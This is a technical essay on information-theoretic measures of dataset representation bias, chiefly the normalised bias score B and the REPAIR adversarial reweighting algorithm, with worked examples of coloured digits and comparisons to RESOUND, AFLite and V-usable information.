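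Longhai Li criticises McFadden's ratio because it breaks down when the outcome is a continuous quantity, such as a weight. The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative, and it changes with the units of measurement. Neither problem affects B, because class labels are categories. The proposed replacement would in fact be worse for this purpose. With natural logarithms it is

1 − exp( −2 I(Z;Y) )

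when the comparison is with a model that has no predictors. For two equally common classes, features that determine the label perfectly score 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, whereas for six classes they score 1 − 1/36 = 0.97. The highest possible score would again depend on the number of classes.

*Faces of Fairness* (2025) also uses a related measure to study demographic bias in datasets of facial expressions. It includes the normalised mutual information between the expression label and the demographic group of the person shown. A high value means that one could partly infer the label from the group alone.

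### An example with two digits and two colours

Suppose a dataset has 500 images of handwritten threes and 500 of handwritten eights. Most threes are red (475 red, 25 green) and most eights are green (475 green, 25 red), so 95% of the images in each class have that class's usual colour. The only feature, z, is the image's colour, with z = 1 for red and z = 0 for green.

The two digits are equally common, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Of the 500 red images, 475 are threes, so the true probability of a three given red is 0.95, and the same goes for an eight given green. The bias estimator can produce exactly these probabilities if the score for "three" exceeds the score for "eight" by

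5.89z − 2.94

For a red image the difference is about 2.94, which the softmax turns into probabilities of 0.95 for a three and 0.05 for an eight. For a green image it is −2.94, and the probabilities swap.

The loss is 0.074 bits on each of the 950 bias-aligned images and 4.322 bits on each of the 50 bias-conflicting ones. The average is

R* = 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.322 = 0.286 bits

so B = 1 − 0.286/1 = 0.714. The 50 bias-conflicting images account for about three-quarters of the total loss, which is why giving them more weight lowers the score so effectively.

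A classifier that predicts from colour is right 95% of the time, so the log ratio is ln(0.95/0.5) = ln 1.9 = 0.64. The table shows both calculations for other strengths of the link.

| Colour matches the digit | H(Y\|Z), bits | Bias score B | Log ratio L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| 75% | 0.811 | 0.189 | 0.41 |
| 95% | 0.286 | 0.714 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.081 | 0.919 | 0.68 |
| 100% | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.69 |

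The log ratio rises fastest when the shortcut is weak. At 75% it is more than halfway to its maximum, whereas B is less than a fifth of the way. Between 95% and 99%, L rises by only 0.04 and B by 0.21, so B is better at distinguishing a strong shortcut from a nearly perfect one. This distinction matters in practice because the number of bias-conflicting images, the only ones that can expose the shortcut, falls from 50 to 10 over that range.

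With ten equally common digits, each with its own colour, B and L both rise even if colour still matches in 95% of images. If the other 5% are spread evenly over the nine wrong colours, H(Y) is 3.32 bits, H(Y|Z) is 0.44 bits, B is 0.87 and L is ln 9.5 = 2.25. B rises much less than L because picking the right digit out of ten takes more information than picking it out of two.

Dividing by H(Y) gives every dataset the same scale from 0 to 1, but the same B can correspond to very different accuracies. Li and Vasconcelos therefore overstate when they write that the division guarantees fair comparisons between datasets with different numbers of classes. Suppose there are ten digits and only two colours, red for the digits 0 to 4 and green for 5 to 9. Colour supplies 1 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify the digit, so B is 0.30, and the best guess is right 20% of the time. With two digits, a B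 of 0.30 corresponds to an accuracy of about 81%. B measures the share of the uncertainty that the features remove, and one cannot calculate the accuracy from it without knowing more about the classes.

### Why the divisor is the entropy of the labels

"Normalised mutual information" usually refers to a different quantity from B. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, list four common divisors: the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean, the larger and the smaller of the two variables' entropies. The arithmetic mean is by far the most popular, and it is the default in *normalized_mutual_info_score*, a function in the standard software library scikit-learn. Using that function to compute B will therefore give a different number.

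Two cases with perfectly consistent colours show how much the choice matters. The first has two digits and four equally common colours, with threes in red or orange and eights in green or blue. In the second, two colours separate ten digits into the two groups of five described above. The mutual information is 1 bit in both cases.

| Divisor | Four colours, two digits | Two colours, ten digits |
|---|---|---|
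| Entropy of the labels, H(Y) | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Geometric mean | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Larger entropy | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Smaller entropy | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Only normalising by H(Y) gives a sensible score in both cases. In the first, colour determines every label, so a measure of representation bias should be 1. Normalising by either mean or by the larger entropy gives a lower score, because the colours contain an extra bit unrelated to the digit. *Proper Correlation Coefficients for Nominal Random Variables* (2025) states that the arithmetic-mean version reaches 1 only when every row and every column in a table of colours against digits has exactly one nonzero entry. The label would then have to determine the colour as well, which is irrelevant to whether colour is a shortcut. In the second case, normalising by the smaller entropy gives 1.00, although colour still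 leaves five possible digits.

Jerdee and colleagues, who study how well an algorithm's grouping of objects matches a known correct grouping, also recommend dividing by the entropy of the correct labels alone. They compare a list of the cities where people live with a list of their countries. The city determines the country but not the reverse, and a symmetric measure hides this difference. They also prove that, when several candidates are compared with the same true labels, this is the only way to normalise that gives a perfect match a score of 1 and never changes which candidate scores highest. For representation bias, the candidates are object, scene and people features. H(Y) is the same for all of them, so B ranks them exactly as mutual information does, whereas a divisor that includes H(Z) could give features a higher score merely because they have less variety.

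In their experiments, however, dividing ordinary mutual information by the entropy of the true labels led to worse choices of algorithm than dividing it by the arithmetic mean of the two entropies. Ordinary mutual information is too high for groupings with far too many groups, and dividing by the mean happened to lower those scores. Jerdee and colleagues therefore correct the mutual information itself and still divide by the entropy of the true labels. A bias estimator that memorises its training examples raises B in a similar way.

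H(Z) is also a poor choice in practice because the features are usually hundreds or thousands of continuous numbers, which gives it the faults that Longhai Li describes for continuous outcomes. Treating each distinct feature vector as a category would not help, because nearly every image would have its own. H(Z) would then be about log₂ n for n images, and the score would fall as the dataset grew even if the link between features and labels stayed the same.

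Researchers looking for shortcuts have nevertheless used other divisors. *Asymmetric Reinforcing against Multi-modal Representation Bias* (2025), which deals with classifiers that combine several kinds of input, uses the geometric mean when estimating how much each kind contributes. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, search for shortcuts in encrypted network traffic. They score each field X of a data packet, such as an address or a timestamp, by its adjusted mutual information with the label:

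( I(X;Y) − E[I] ) / ( max{H(X), H(Y)} − E[I] )

Here E[I] is the mutual information expected if the labels were shuffled at random. Subtracting it sensibly guards against chance matches, which fields with many values produce easily. But dividing by the larger entropy risks hiding shortcuts. A field with 256 equally common values has an entropy of 8 bits, so even if it determined a two-class label perfectly, it would score at most 1/8. Wang and colleagues examine only the highest-ranked fields and might miss such a field. They also score one field at a time, whereas B covers everything a linear classifier can extract from all the features together.

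### Why differentiability matters

Accuracy changes only when one class's score overtakes another's. If the bias estimator gives the correct digit a probability of 0.60 and a small change in its weights raises this to 0.61, the accuracy stays the same, but the loss on that image falls from 0.737 to 0.713 bits. Networks learn by following such small changes, and a small change in the weights almost never affects accuracy.

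With natural logarithms, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the score s_k is p_k − 1 if k is the correct class and p_k otherwise. In the example, raising the correct digit's score by a small amount lowers the loss by 0.40 times that amount. Since H(Y) does not depend on θ, B is also smooth, and training the bias estimator in the ordinary way maximises B.

Li and colleagues had no gradient to follow when they tried to build less biased datasets from existing ones. They selected whole classes, and because the bias of each class depends on which others are present, they had to measure every combination. There are about 10.6 million ways to choose three of the 400 Kinetics classes, and they did not try larger sets. With B, one can weight every example and adjust all the weights gradually, as Li and Vasconcelos do in REPAIR.

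### Held-out accuracy as a third definition

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, returned to accuracy for AFLite, a method that filters predictable examples out of a dataset. They define the representation bias of features Φ in a dataset S, with respect to a family of models 𝓜, as the best accuracy that models in 𝓜 can achieve on examples they have not trained on. To make this precise, they choose a random subset T of the data, train a model on the rest, measure its accuracy on T, and average over the possible choices of T:

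A(Φ, S, 𝓜) = E_T[ accuracy on T of a model trained on S without T ]

For the red and green digits, A is 0.95. The accuracies calculated from the RESOUND table are closely related to A. They use linear classifiers as the family and a single fixed split instead of many random ones.

The third definition improves on B by naming the family of models, which B leaves implicit in the bias estimator. For example, if two classes of points form concentric rings and each point's features are its coordinates, the features determine the class completely, so I(Z;Y)/H(Y) is 1. But no straight line separates the rings, and if they are symmetrical the best linear layer can only output the class frequencies, so 1 − R*/H(Y) is 0. The dataset's bias is therefore different for a linear family than for a family of curved boundaries.

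Le Bras and colleagues also contrast REPAIR, which relies on the classifier's loss during training, with AFLite, which uses accuracy on held-out examples. REPAIR does use the training loss to find its weights, but the definition of B does not require it. Li and Vasconcelos calculated B on separate test images when they measured the colour bias of their digits.

| | RESOUND's log ratio L | REPAIR's bias score B | AFLite's accuracy A |
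|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | ln(M/M_rnd) | 1 − R*/H(Y) | Average held-out accuracy |
| Useless features, K equal classes | 0 | 0 | 1/K |
| Features that determine the label | ln K | 1 | 1, if the family can learn the rule |
| Two digits, colour right in 95% | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Ten digits, colour right in 95% | 2.25 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Models considered | Any in the definition, linear in practice | A linear layer and softmax | A stated family, usually linear |
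| Smooth in the classifier's weights | No | Yes | No |

A is the easiest of the three to explain, but it means little without the class frequencies. An accuracy of 0.95 could come from a strong shortcut or from a dataset in which 95% of the examples share one label. Using the same name for all three measures can also mislead readers. With two equally common digits and two colours, a "representation bias" of 0.5 means that colour predicts the digit correctly 50% of the time by AFLite's definition, 82% by RESOUND's and 89% by REPAIR's.

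## What the bias score does not tell

### A linear score instead of mutual information

A bias score of 0 may only mean that a linear classifier cannot use the information in the features, as with the concentric rings. This can also happen with binary features. Suppose a dataset contains printed threes and eights. Every three is in red ink on light paper or green ink on dark paper, every eight is in red ink on dark paper or green ink on light paper, and the four combinations are equally common. Let z₁ be 1 for red ink and 0 for green, and let z₂ be 1 for light paper and 0 for dark. The digit is then an eight exactly when z₁ and z₂ differ, which is the exclusive or (XOR) of the two features.

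Neither feature is any use alone, since half the red images are threes and half are eights, and the same goes for the images on light paper. Together they determine the digit, so I(Z;Y) is 1 bit and I(Z;Y)/H(Y) is 1. The bias estimator, however, can only add a contribution from the ink to a contribution from the paper:

s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + b

Here s is the score for "eight" minus the score for "three". When w₁, w₂ and b are all zero, each digit gets a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 1 bit. Raising w₁ a little makes "eight" more probable for every red image, which lowers the loss on half of them and raises it equally on the other half. Small changes to w₂ and b cancel out in the same way. Because the loss of logistic regression is convex, larger changes can't lower it either. R* is therefore 1 bit, and the bias score is 0.

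Now add a third feature, z₃ = z₁z₂. The rule

s = 20(z₁ + z₂ − 2z₃) − 10

gives +10 for every eight and −10 for every three. The loss drops below 0.0001 bits and the bias score jumps to almost exactly 1. The mutual information is still 1 bit, because z₃ only repeats what z₁ and z₂ already contain. A small neural network can compute such a product for itself, so it could learn this shortcut from a dataset that scored 0 on ink and paper.

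Estimating the true mutual information would have been worse for Li and Vasconcelos, because it cannot rank representations from which the input can be recovered. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) restates the standard theorem that processing the features can never increase their mutual information with the label, and that a one-to-one transformation leaves it unchanged. Every φ from which the input can be recovered therefore has the same I(Z;Y), equal to I(X;Y).

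They do exist. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built an image network that one can run backwards, recovering ImageNet photographs with a relative error of about three parts in a million. It misclassified 26.7% of the validation images, against 24.7% for a standard network of similar size. They also took the features at each depth, averaged them over the positions in the image, and trained a linear classifier to recognise 100 classes. Its accuracy rose with depth and ended slightly above the 77% of the network itself. Yet the full features at every depth have the same mutual information with the label. (The averaging discards information, but it is a linear step, so this is still a linear classifier on the full features.)

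Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that transformer language models give different texts different features. In billions of tests on six models, they found no two texts with the same features. No such proof exists for ordinary image networks, but with 2,048 real-valued features per frame, two clips in a dataset will hardly ever have identical vectors. A classifier with unlimited capacity could then give every clip its correct label, and object, scene and people features would all have a bias score of 1.

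Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined the quantity that the bias score does measure. They start from a predictive family V, the set of models that the observer may use, and require that a model can always ignore its input. The remaining uncertainty about the label is the lowest loss within the family:

H_V(Y|Z) = min over f in V of E[ −log f[Z](Y) ]

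H_V(Y) is the same minimum for models that receive an empty input. The V-information, or usable information, is the difference:

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear layers with a softmax, H_V(Y|Z) is R* and H_V(Y) is H(Y), so

1 − R*/H(Y) = I_V(Z → Y) / H(Y)

The bias score is thus the usable share of the label's entropy, for a linear user.

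Usable information behaves differently from mutual information. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an encrypted message contains as much information about an opponent's plans as the plain text, but nobody can use that information without the key. Decryption creates usable information, just as z₃ did. In one of their experiments, handwritten digits move across the frames of a video in a fully predictable way, so every pair of frames has the same mutual information. By measuring usable information with an image-prediction network as the family, they could still recover the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high mutual information with a label but little usable information about it.

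The question of how strong the classifier should be also arises with probes, which are classifiers trained on a language model's frozen features to predict something like a word's part of speech. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue that researchers should always use the best probe available, because any probe's expected loss is at least H(Y|Z) and the best probe gives the closest estimate of it. They also point out that if the features determine the sentence, a perfect probe reveals only how much information the sentence contains about Y, which does not depend on the language model. They end by urging researchers to study instead how easily a classifier can extract the information.

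Ease of extraction is also the better thing to measure for dataset bias, because shortcuts are harmful when they are easy to learn. I think this is a good defence of the linear layer, though it is not the one Li and Vasconcelos gave. But a score holds only for the family of classifiers used to compute it. Xu and colleagues trained features from which one kind of neural network could not predict a sensitive attribute such as race or gender, then tested other kinds of network on the same features. On three standard datasets, the other kinds could usually extract more information about the attribute. Similarly, a low score with linear classifiers is weak evidence about what a deep network can extract.

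Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, used the idea to measure how hard a dataset is for a given model family. The less usable information the inputs contain, the harder the dataset. They train a language model such as BERT twice, once with the inputs and once with empty strings, and subtract the first model's loss on new examples from the second's. In one of their datasets, SNLI, the task is to decide whether a sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. The premise and hypothesis together gave about 1.19 bits of usable information, and the hypothesis alone, which should be nearly useless, gave about 0.57. Three equally common classes have an entropy of 1.58 bits, so the equivalent of the bias score is about 0.36 for the hypothesis and 0.75 for the full input. Shuffling the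 words in the full input lowered the usable information only slightly, to about 1.11 bits.

In a collection of posts labelled for hate speech, the text held 0.724 bits of information about the label, and 50 potentially offensive words accounted for 0.490 of them. Ethayarajh and colleagues also calculate how much the input raises the log-probability of the correct label for each example. In the earlier dataset of red and green digits, this value is 0.93 bits for a bias-aligned image and −3.32 for a bias-conflicting one. Negative values have other causes too. Some of the lowest-scoring sentences in CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, were mislabelled. *Data Checklist* (2024) uses the same measure in a set of unit tests for datasets.

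### Errors in estimating the score

Even with the family fixed, the score depends on a finite dataset and an imperfectly trained classifier. A bias estimator with too strong a penalty on its weights, or too little training, has a loss above R* and therefore understates the bias. Overfitting can raise or lower the score, depending on which clips one uses to measure the loss. With 2,048 features and fewer training clips than that, a linear layer can usually reproduce any labels, even random ones, so its score on those clips would be close to 1. On new clips, a classifier that has memorised its training labels assigns high probability to wrong labels, so the score falls and can even drop below zero.

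Ethayarajh and colleagues saw the second effect when they trained four language models on SNLI for ten passes through the data. By the end, the usable information on test examples was at its lowest, although accuracy was only slightly below its peak. The models had become less certain of the right answers well before they started giving wrong ones. High test accuracy therefore does not guarantee that the loss estimates the bias well.

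To prevent overfitting, Li and Vasconcelos computed the score with five penalties, from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁵, and took the highest. This is sensible if the scores are measured on new clips. Each score then tends to fall below the best a linear layer could achieve, so the highest is probably the closest, although it may be slightly inflated by luck. On the training clips, the same rule would select the weakest penalty, which allows the most memorising. Their scores hardly changed when they discarded clips at random, which is reassuring because overfitting should have worsened as the datasets shrank.

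Restricting the family makes the error easier to bound. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, an estimate from N examples differs from the true usable information by at most

4R_N + 2c √(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

R_N measures how flexible the family is and typically shrinks like 1/√N, and c bounds the absolute value of the log-probabilities. For the 13,320 clips of UCF101, with c = 5 nats and 95% confidence, the second term alone is about 0.34 bits. The label entropy is at most 6.66 bits, so this term allows an error of about 0.05 in the bias score, and the first term adds to it. The actual error is usually smaller than such guarantees allow, but they are a reason for caution about small differences in the score.

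*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves a much more serious limit for mutual information in general. If a method computes a lower bound from N samples and is right with 99% probability for every possible distribution, that bound will almost never exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats, however large the true value. This is because an event with probability 1/N is missing from a sample of N at least a quarter of the time, yet it can change the true value a great deal. Foresti and colleagues also list the required sample size, which grows exponentially with the true mutual information, among the basic obstacles. In their tests, no class of estimators performed best in every case.

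This limit hardly affects the bias score. For UCF101 the limit is about 24 nats, or 35 bits, well above the label's entropy, which is the most information that features can provide about the label. The limit matters for pairs of long vectors that may share hundreds of bits. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating two entropies separately and subtracting, as Li and Vasconcelos do, and warn that the result could be too high or too low. But here the first entropy comes from class frequencies, which are easy to estimate, so on new examples the result is mostly too low. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) gives a more favourable assessment of neural estimators, provided that the dependence involves only a few hidden dimensions, the network is flexible enough and the dataset is large. Even a perfect estimate would still have the problem with one-to-one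 representations.

Comparisons between representations need the most care. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, whose features for a word depend on the whole sentence, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. BERT's features must contain at least as much information about the word's part of speech as fastText's, because one can in principle recover the word from them. In Turkish, however, the estimated remaining uncertainty about the part of speech was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText, although Pimentel and colleagues had trained 50 networks for each estimate and kept the best. Object features might similarly score higher than scene features just because a classifier can learn to use them from fewer examples.

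### Shortcuts and legitimate cues

The bias score does not distinguish a shortcut, such as the piano, from a legitimate cue, such as a kitchen's cooker. It also measures only one representation at a time. If colour gives 0.71 bits of information about a digit, the score does not show whether the digit's shape gives the same information and more.

Partial information decomposition is a way of sorting this out. It splits the information that two sets of features, here a cue C and the core features F, jointly provide about the label into four parts:

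I(Y;C,F) = Uni(Y:C|F) + Uni(Y:F|C) + Red(Y:C,F) + Syn(Y:C,F)

The first two are the unique information in the cue and in the core features. Redundant information is available from either, and synergistic information only from both together. In the XOR dataset, ink and paper have 1 bit of synergistic information and none of the other kinds. If shape always identifies the digit in the red and green digits, all of colour's 0.714 bits are redundant, shape has 0.286 bits of unique information, and colour has none.

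Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*, propose the unique information in the cue as a measure of how spurious a dataset is. They use an existing definition,

Uni(Y:C|F) = min over Q of I_Q(Y;C|F)

where Q ranges over all joint distributions that preserve the observed relation between label and cue and between label and core features. It is zero exactly when one could replace the cue, for the purpose of predicting the label, with some randomised function of the core features. It can only grow as one adds features to the cue, and only shrink as one adds them to the core.

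Halder and colleagues tested the measure on Waterbirds and on two versions of Dominoes, in which each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. The task is to recognise the vehicle, and the digit is the misleading cue. They grouped the cues and the core features into clusters, estimated the four parts from the cluster frequencies, and separately trained an image network. They then repeated everything with equal numbers of each combination of label and cue.

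| Dataset | Unique information in the cue, bits | Accuracy on the worst group | Unique information after balancing | Accuracy on the worst group after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.167 | 29.8% | 0.0001 | 86.6% |
| Dominoes 1.0 | 0.173 | 90.7% | 0.0002 | 91.4% |
| Dominoes 2.0 | 0.562 | 79.8% | 0.246 | 86.9% |

Within each dataset, balancing lowers the unique information and raises the accuracy, as Halder and colleagues predicted. But the measure fails badly across datasets. Waterbirds and Dominoes 1.0 have almost the same unique information, but accuracy on the worst group is 29.8% in one and 90.7% in the other. The estimate of 0.246 bits for the balanced Dominoes 2.0 is also suspicious, since a digit that appears equally often with cars and trucks should give no information about the vehicle. Halder and colleagues warn that a small change in the data can greatly affect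 the estimates.

A more basic objection is that, by definition, the cue has no unique information when the core features determine the label, however strong the shortcut, because no uncertainty is left for the cue to remove. In Waterbirds the bird determines the label, so the true value should be zero. The estimate is 0.167 because the clustering discarded most of the information in the pictures. After clustering, the core features carry only 0.006 bits about the kind of bird, counting both unique and redundant information, although Kirichenko and colleagues' network could recognise the birds very well against plain grey. The estimate therefore depends on which information the clustering preserves, and amounts to another kind of usable information.

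Ethayarajh and colleagues use a more direct alternative, conditional V-information, which compares the loss of a model that sees one attribute with the loss of a model that sees two. In the hate-speech data, the 50 offensive words provided 0.490 bits of information about the label on their own and 0.482 bits beyond what the sentiment of the post provided, so sentiment does not explain why the words predict the label.

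Both methods require someone to separate the features into groups first. Halder and colleagues acknowledge that this is not always straightforward. For Waterbirds they used masks that outlined each bird, but a mask would not determine how to group the features in the piano example.

### Strong biases that do no harm

A dataset can have a high bias score and still produce a classifier that does not rely on the shortcut. In Nam and colleagues' experiment with coloured digits, the correlation between colour and digit lowered a network's accuracy by 47.79% when the task was to recognise the digit, but by only 0.03% when the task was to recognise the colour.

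The bias score is the same in both directions. Consider a dataset with ten equally common digits and ten equally common colours, where digit and colour match in 99% of images and the mismatches are spread evenly. Knowing either attribute leaves about 0.11 of the other's 3.32 bits unresolved, which gives a score of 0.97. Two datasets with the same score can therefore cause very different amounts of harm, even when the score measures the information exactly.

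Nam and colleagues found the same pattern in small photographs of ten kinds of object with ten kinds of artificial corruption. Accuracy on the objects fell from 80.0% to 22.7% when the corruption was the misleading cue, but accuracy on the corruptions fell only from 99.6% to 98.3% when the object was the misleading cue. A second set of corruptions gave similar results. Nam and colleagues call a bias malignant if it lowers performance on unbiased test data and benign if it does not. Barbano, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2022) adopt both terms in *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations*.

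Their explanation is that a bias becomes malignant when the cue is easier to learn than the target. This risks being circular if the drop in accuracy is the only sign of which attribute is easier. The training losses provide some separate evidence. Under a malignant bias, the loss on bias-aligned examples quickly fell towards zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting ones rose at first and fell only later. Under a benign bias, the two loss curves were almost the same. Nam and colleagues later used this difference to build a training method.

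If the explanation is right, no score for a single cue can predict the harm, because the harm also depends on how hard the target is to learn. It would make sense to compare how much usable information the input contains about the cue and about the target, using the same limited family of classifiers for both. For the digits, a weak classifier would probably extract colour from the pixels much more easily than shape. But the result would depend on the family chosen, and different features may be easy to learn for the network that is eventually trained.

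The alternative is to examine the trained model instead of the dataset. Barbano and colleagues propose a measure of a model's bias. On digits with coloured backgrounds, they found that an ordinarily trained network's features grouped the images by background colour instead of by digit. A more direct test is to count the mistakes that a shortcut would cause, as in the 2026 experiments on robot models. This test requires a trained model and bias-conflicting examples, whereas the bias score requires training nothing larger than a linear layer.

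## How adversarial sample weighting works

The bias score is quick to compute and changes smoothly, so one can try to lower it as well as measure it. REPAIR leaves each image or clip unchanged and gives it a sample weight w_i between 0 and 1, which is the probability of keeping it. The aim is to find the weights that minimise the resampled dataset's bias score B for one chosen representation φ, such as colour or the objects visible in a single frame.

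### The objective

The calculation of B needs a loss, class frequencies and an entropy, and each now has a weighted version. Let ℓ_i = −log P(y_i | z_i; θ) be the bias estimator's loss on example i, and let W be the sum of all the weights. The weighted risk is the weighted average of the losses:

R(w, θ) = Σ_i w_i ℓ_i / W

The weighted frequency of a class is its share of the total weight:

p′_y = W_y / W, where W_y is the sum of w_i over the examples of class y

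The weighted entropy of the labels follows from these frequencies:

H(w) = −Σ_i (w_i / W) log p′_{y_i}

Li and Vasconcelos put the weighted risk and entropy into the formula for the bias score and call the result V:

V(w, θ) = 1 − R(w, θ) / H(w)

REPAIR then solves

min over w of max over θ of V(w, θ)

For fixed weights, the inner part is ordinary training of the bias estimator on the weighted loss, and the maximum is the bias score of the reweighted dataset. The outer part selects the weights that make this maximum as low as possible. In game theory terms, this is a two-player game in which training the estimator raises V by improving its predictions of the labels from the features, and adjusting the weights lowers V by favouring examples on which those predictions fail. The maximisation is inside the minimisation because weights that make one estimator fail are useless if a retrained estimator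 can predict the labels again.

"Adversarial" refers to this opposition. Li and Vasconcelos compare their procedure to the training of generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones. The term is unrelated to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier go wrong. Adversarial feature learning changes the representation, whereas REPAIR keeps the representation φ frozen and changes how often each example appears. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (Dehdashtian, He and colleagues, 2024), a survey that Li and Vasconcelos co-wrote, therefore lists REPAIR among the methods that rebalance data.

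### The algorithm

1. **Extract the features.** Run every example through the frozen φ once and store the result, z_i. For the coloured digits, z_i is just the red, green and blue values of the digit's colour. For videos, Li and Vasconcelos used ResNet-50, an image network trained on ImageNet.
2. **Set up the weights.** Give each example an unrestricted number ω_i and let w_i = 1/(1 + exp(−ω_i)). This function, the sigmoid, keeps w_i between 0 and 1 for any ω_i. An ω_i of 0 gives a weight of 0.5.
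3. **Draw a mini-batch.** Take a small random set of examples and divide each weight by the average weight, which gives r_i = w_i / w̄.
4. **Update the bias estimator.** Change θ slightly in the direction that lowers the average of r_i ℓ_i over the mini-batch. The learning rate γ_θ sets the size of the change.
5. **Update the weights.** Change each ω_i in the mini-batch slightly in the direction that lowers V, with learning rate γ_w.
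6. **Repeat** steps 3 to 5 many times.
7. **Resample.** Use the final weights to decide which examples to keep, and discard the bias estimator.

For the coloured digits, Li and Vasconcelos set γ_θ to 10⁻³ and γ_w to 10, and trained for 200 passes through the data. For the videos, they ran 20,000 iterations with the same γ_θ and set γ_w to 10⁻³ times the number of videos, about 13 for UCF101 and 240 for Kinetics. They scaled γ_w with the size of the dataset because a larger dataset has more weights to learn.

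When training with mini-batches, it is safer to calculate the entropy from class frequencies p′_y over the whole dataset than over each batch. A batch of 100 clips contains at most 100 classes, so the entropy within the batch is at most 6.6 bits, whereas the entropy over the 400 Kinetics classes can reach 8.6 bits. Calculating the frequencies over the whole dataset takes little computation because it requires only the labels and the current weights.

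### Which weights rise and which fall

The derivative of V with respect to a single weight does not appear in Li and Vasconcelos's paper, but it takes only a few lines. Let h_i = −log p′_{y_i}, which is the loss on example i of a classifier that knows only the class frequencies. Multiplying the top and bottom of R/H by W gives

V = 1 − N/E, with N = Σ_i w_i ℓ_i and E = Σ_i w_i h_i

The derivative of N with respect to w_j is simply ℓ_j. E looks harder, because changing w_j changes the class frequencies and hence every h_i. Written in terms of the class totals, however,

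E = W ln W − Σ_y W_y ln W_y

and raising w_j raises only W and the total of its own class. The derivative is

(ln W + 1) − (ln W_{y_j} + 1) = −ln p′_{y_j} = h_j

The effects on the other examples cancel out. The rule for differentiating a fraction then gives

∂V/∂w_j = ( (R/H) h_j − ℓ_j ) / (W H)

Step 5 lowers V, so w_j rises when this derivative is negative, which happens when

ℓ_j / h_j > R / H

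The left side compares the loss on example j with the loss from knowing only the class frequencies. The right side is the same comparison for the whole dataset, and it equals 1 − V. An example therefore gains weight if the features help less with its label than they do on average. If the classes are equally common, every h_j equals H and the condition becomes ℓ_j > R, so an example gains weight if its loss is above average.

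This step raises the weights of examples whose loss is above the average, R, so Li and Vasconcelos are only roughly right to describe it as giving larger weights to misclassified examples. In the dataset of red and green digits, R is 0.286 bits. An image whose digit gets a probability of 0.6 is classified correctly, but its loss is 0.737 bits, so its weight rises. With many classes, a misclassified example can lose weight. Suppose the average loss on 101 equally common actions is 3 bits, and the estimator gives a clip's true class a probability of 0.4 and another class 0.5. The clip's loss is only 1.32 bits, so its weight falls.

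The algorithm changes ω_j and not w_j itself, which multiplies the derivative by the slope of the sigmoid, w_j(1 − w_j). The full update is

ω_j ← ω_j + γ_w w_j (1 − w_j) (ℓ_j − (R/H) h_j) / (W H)

The learning rate γ_w is set in proportion to the number of videos because each derivative has W in its denominator. On a dataset ten times as large, W is about ten times as large and each derivative is about a tenth of the size, so a fixed γ_w would hardly move the weights. Scaling γ_w with the dataset cancels this effect. The same scaling works with mini-batches because, although the total weight in a batch is much smaller than W and each update is therefore larger, each example's weight is updated less often.

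### Why the weights do not all fall to zero

The weights do not drift towards zero, even though an empty dataset would have no shortcuts, because V depends only on the relative weights. Halving every w_i halves both N and E, so N/E and therefore V stay the same.

The updates reflect this. If one multiplies each derivative by its weight and adds the results, the total is always zero:

Σ_j w_j ∂V/∂w_j = ( (R/H) H − R ) / H = 0

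In the two-digit dataset with equal weights, each of the 950 bias-aligned images has a loss 0.212 bits below average, and each of the 50 bias-conflicting images has a loss 4.036 bits above it. These differences add up to about 202 bits in each group, so the total upward push on the weights equals the total downward push. When the weights use the sigmoid and the steps are very small, the sum of ω_j + exp(ω_j) over all examples stays constant. This sum would fall if every ω_j fell, so some weights must rise whenever others drop. Li and Vasconcelos report that the weights did not all go to zero on their video datasets.

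### What the entropy term does

Dividing the loss by the entropy keeps REPAIR from changing the weights just because one class is rarer. Suppose a dataset has 900 threes and 100 eights, and its features are pure noise. The bias estimator does best by giving "three" a probability of 0.9 for every image, so its loss is 0.152 bits on each three and 3.322 bits on each eight. If REPAIR only maximised the weighted loss, it would increase the weights of the eights until both classes had the same total weight. That may be desirable, but it has nothing to do with shortcuts. With the division, ℓ_j/h_j is 1 for every image because ℓ_j equals h_j. R/H is also 1, so no weight changes.

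Because of the same division, an example in a rare class needs a larger loss to gain weight. If R/H is 0.5 in a dataset with these class frequencies, a loss of 1 bit raises the weight of a three, whose ratio is 6.6, and lowers the weight of an eight, whose ratio is 0.3.

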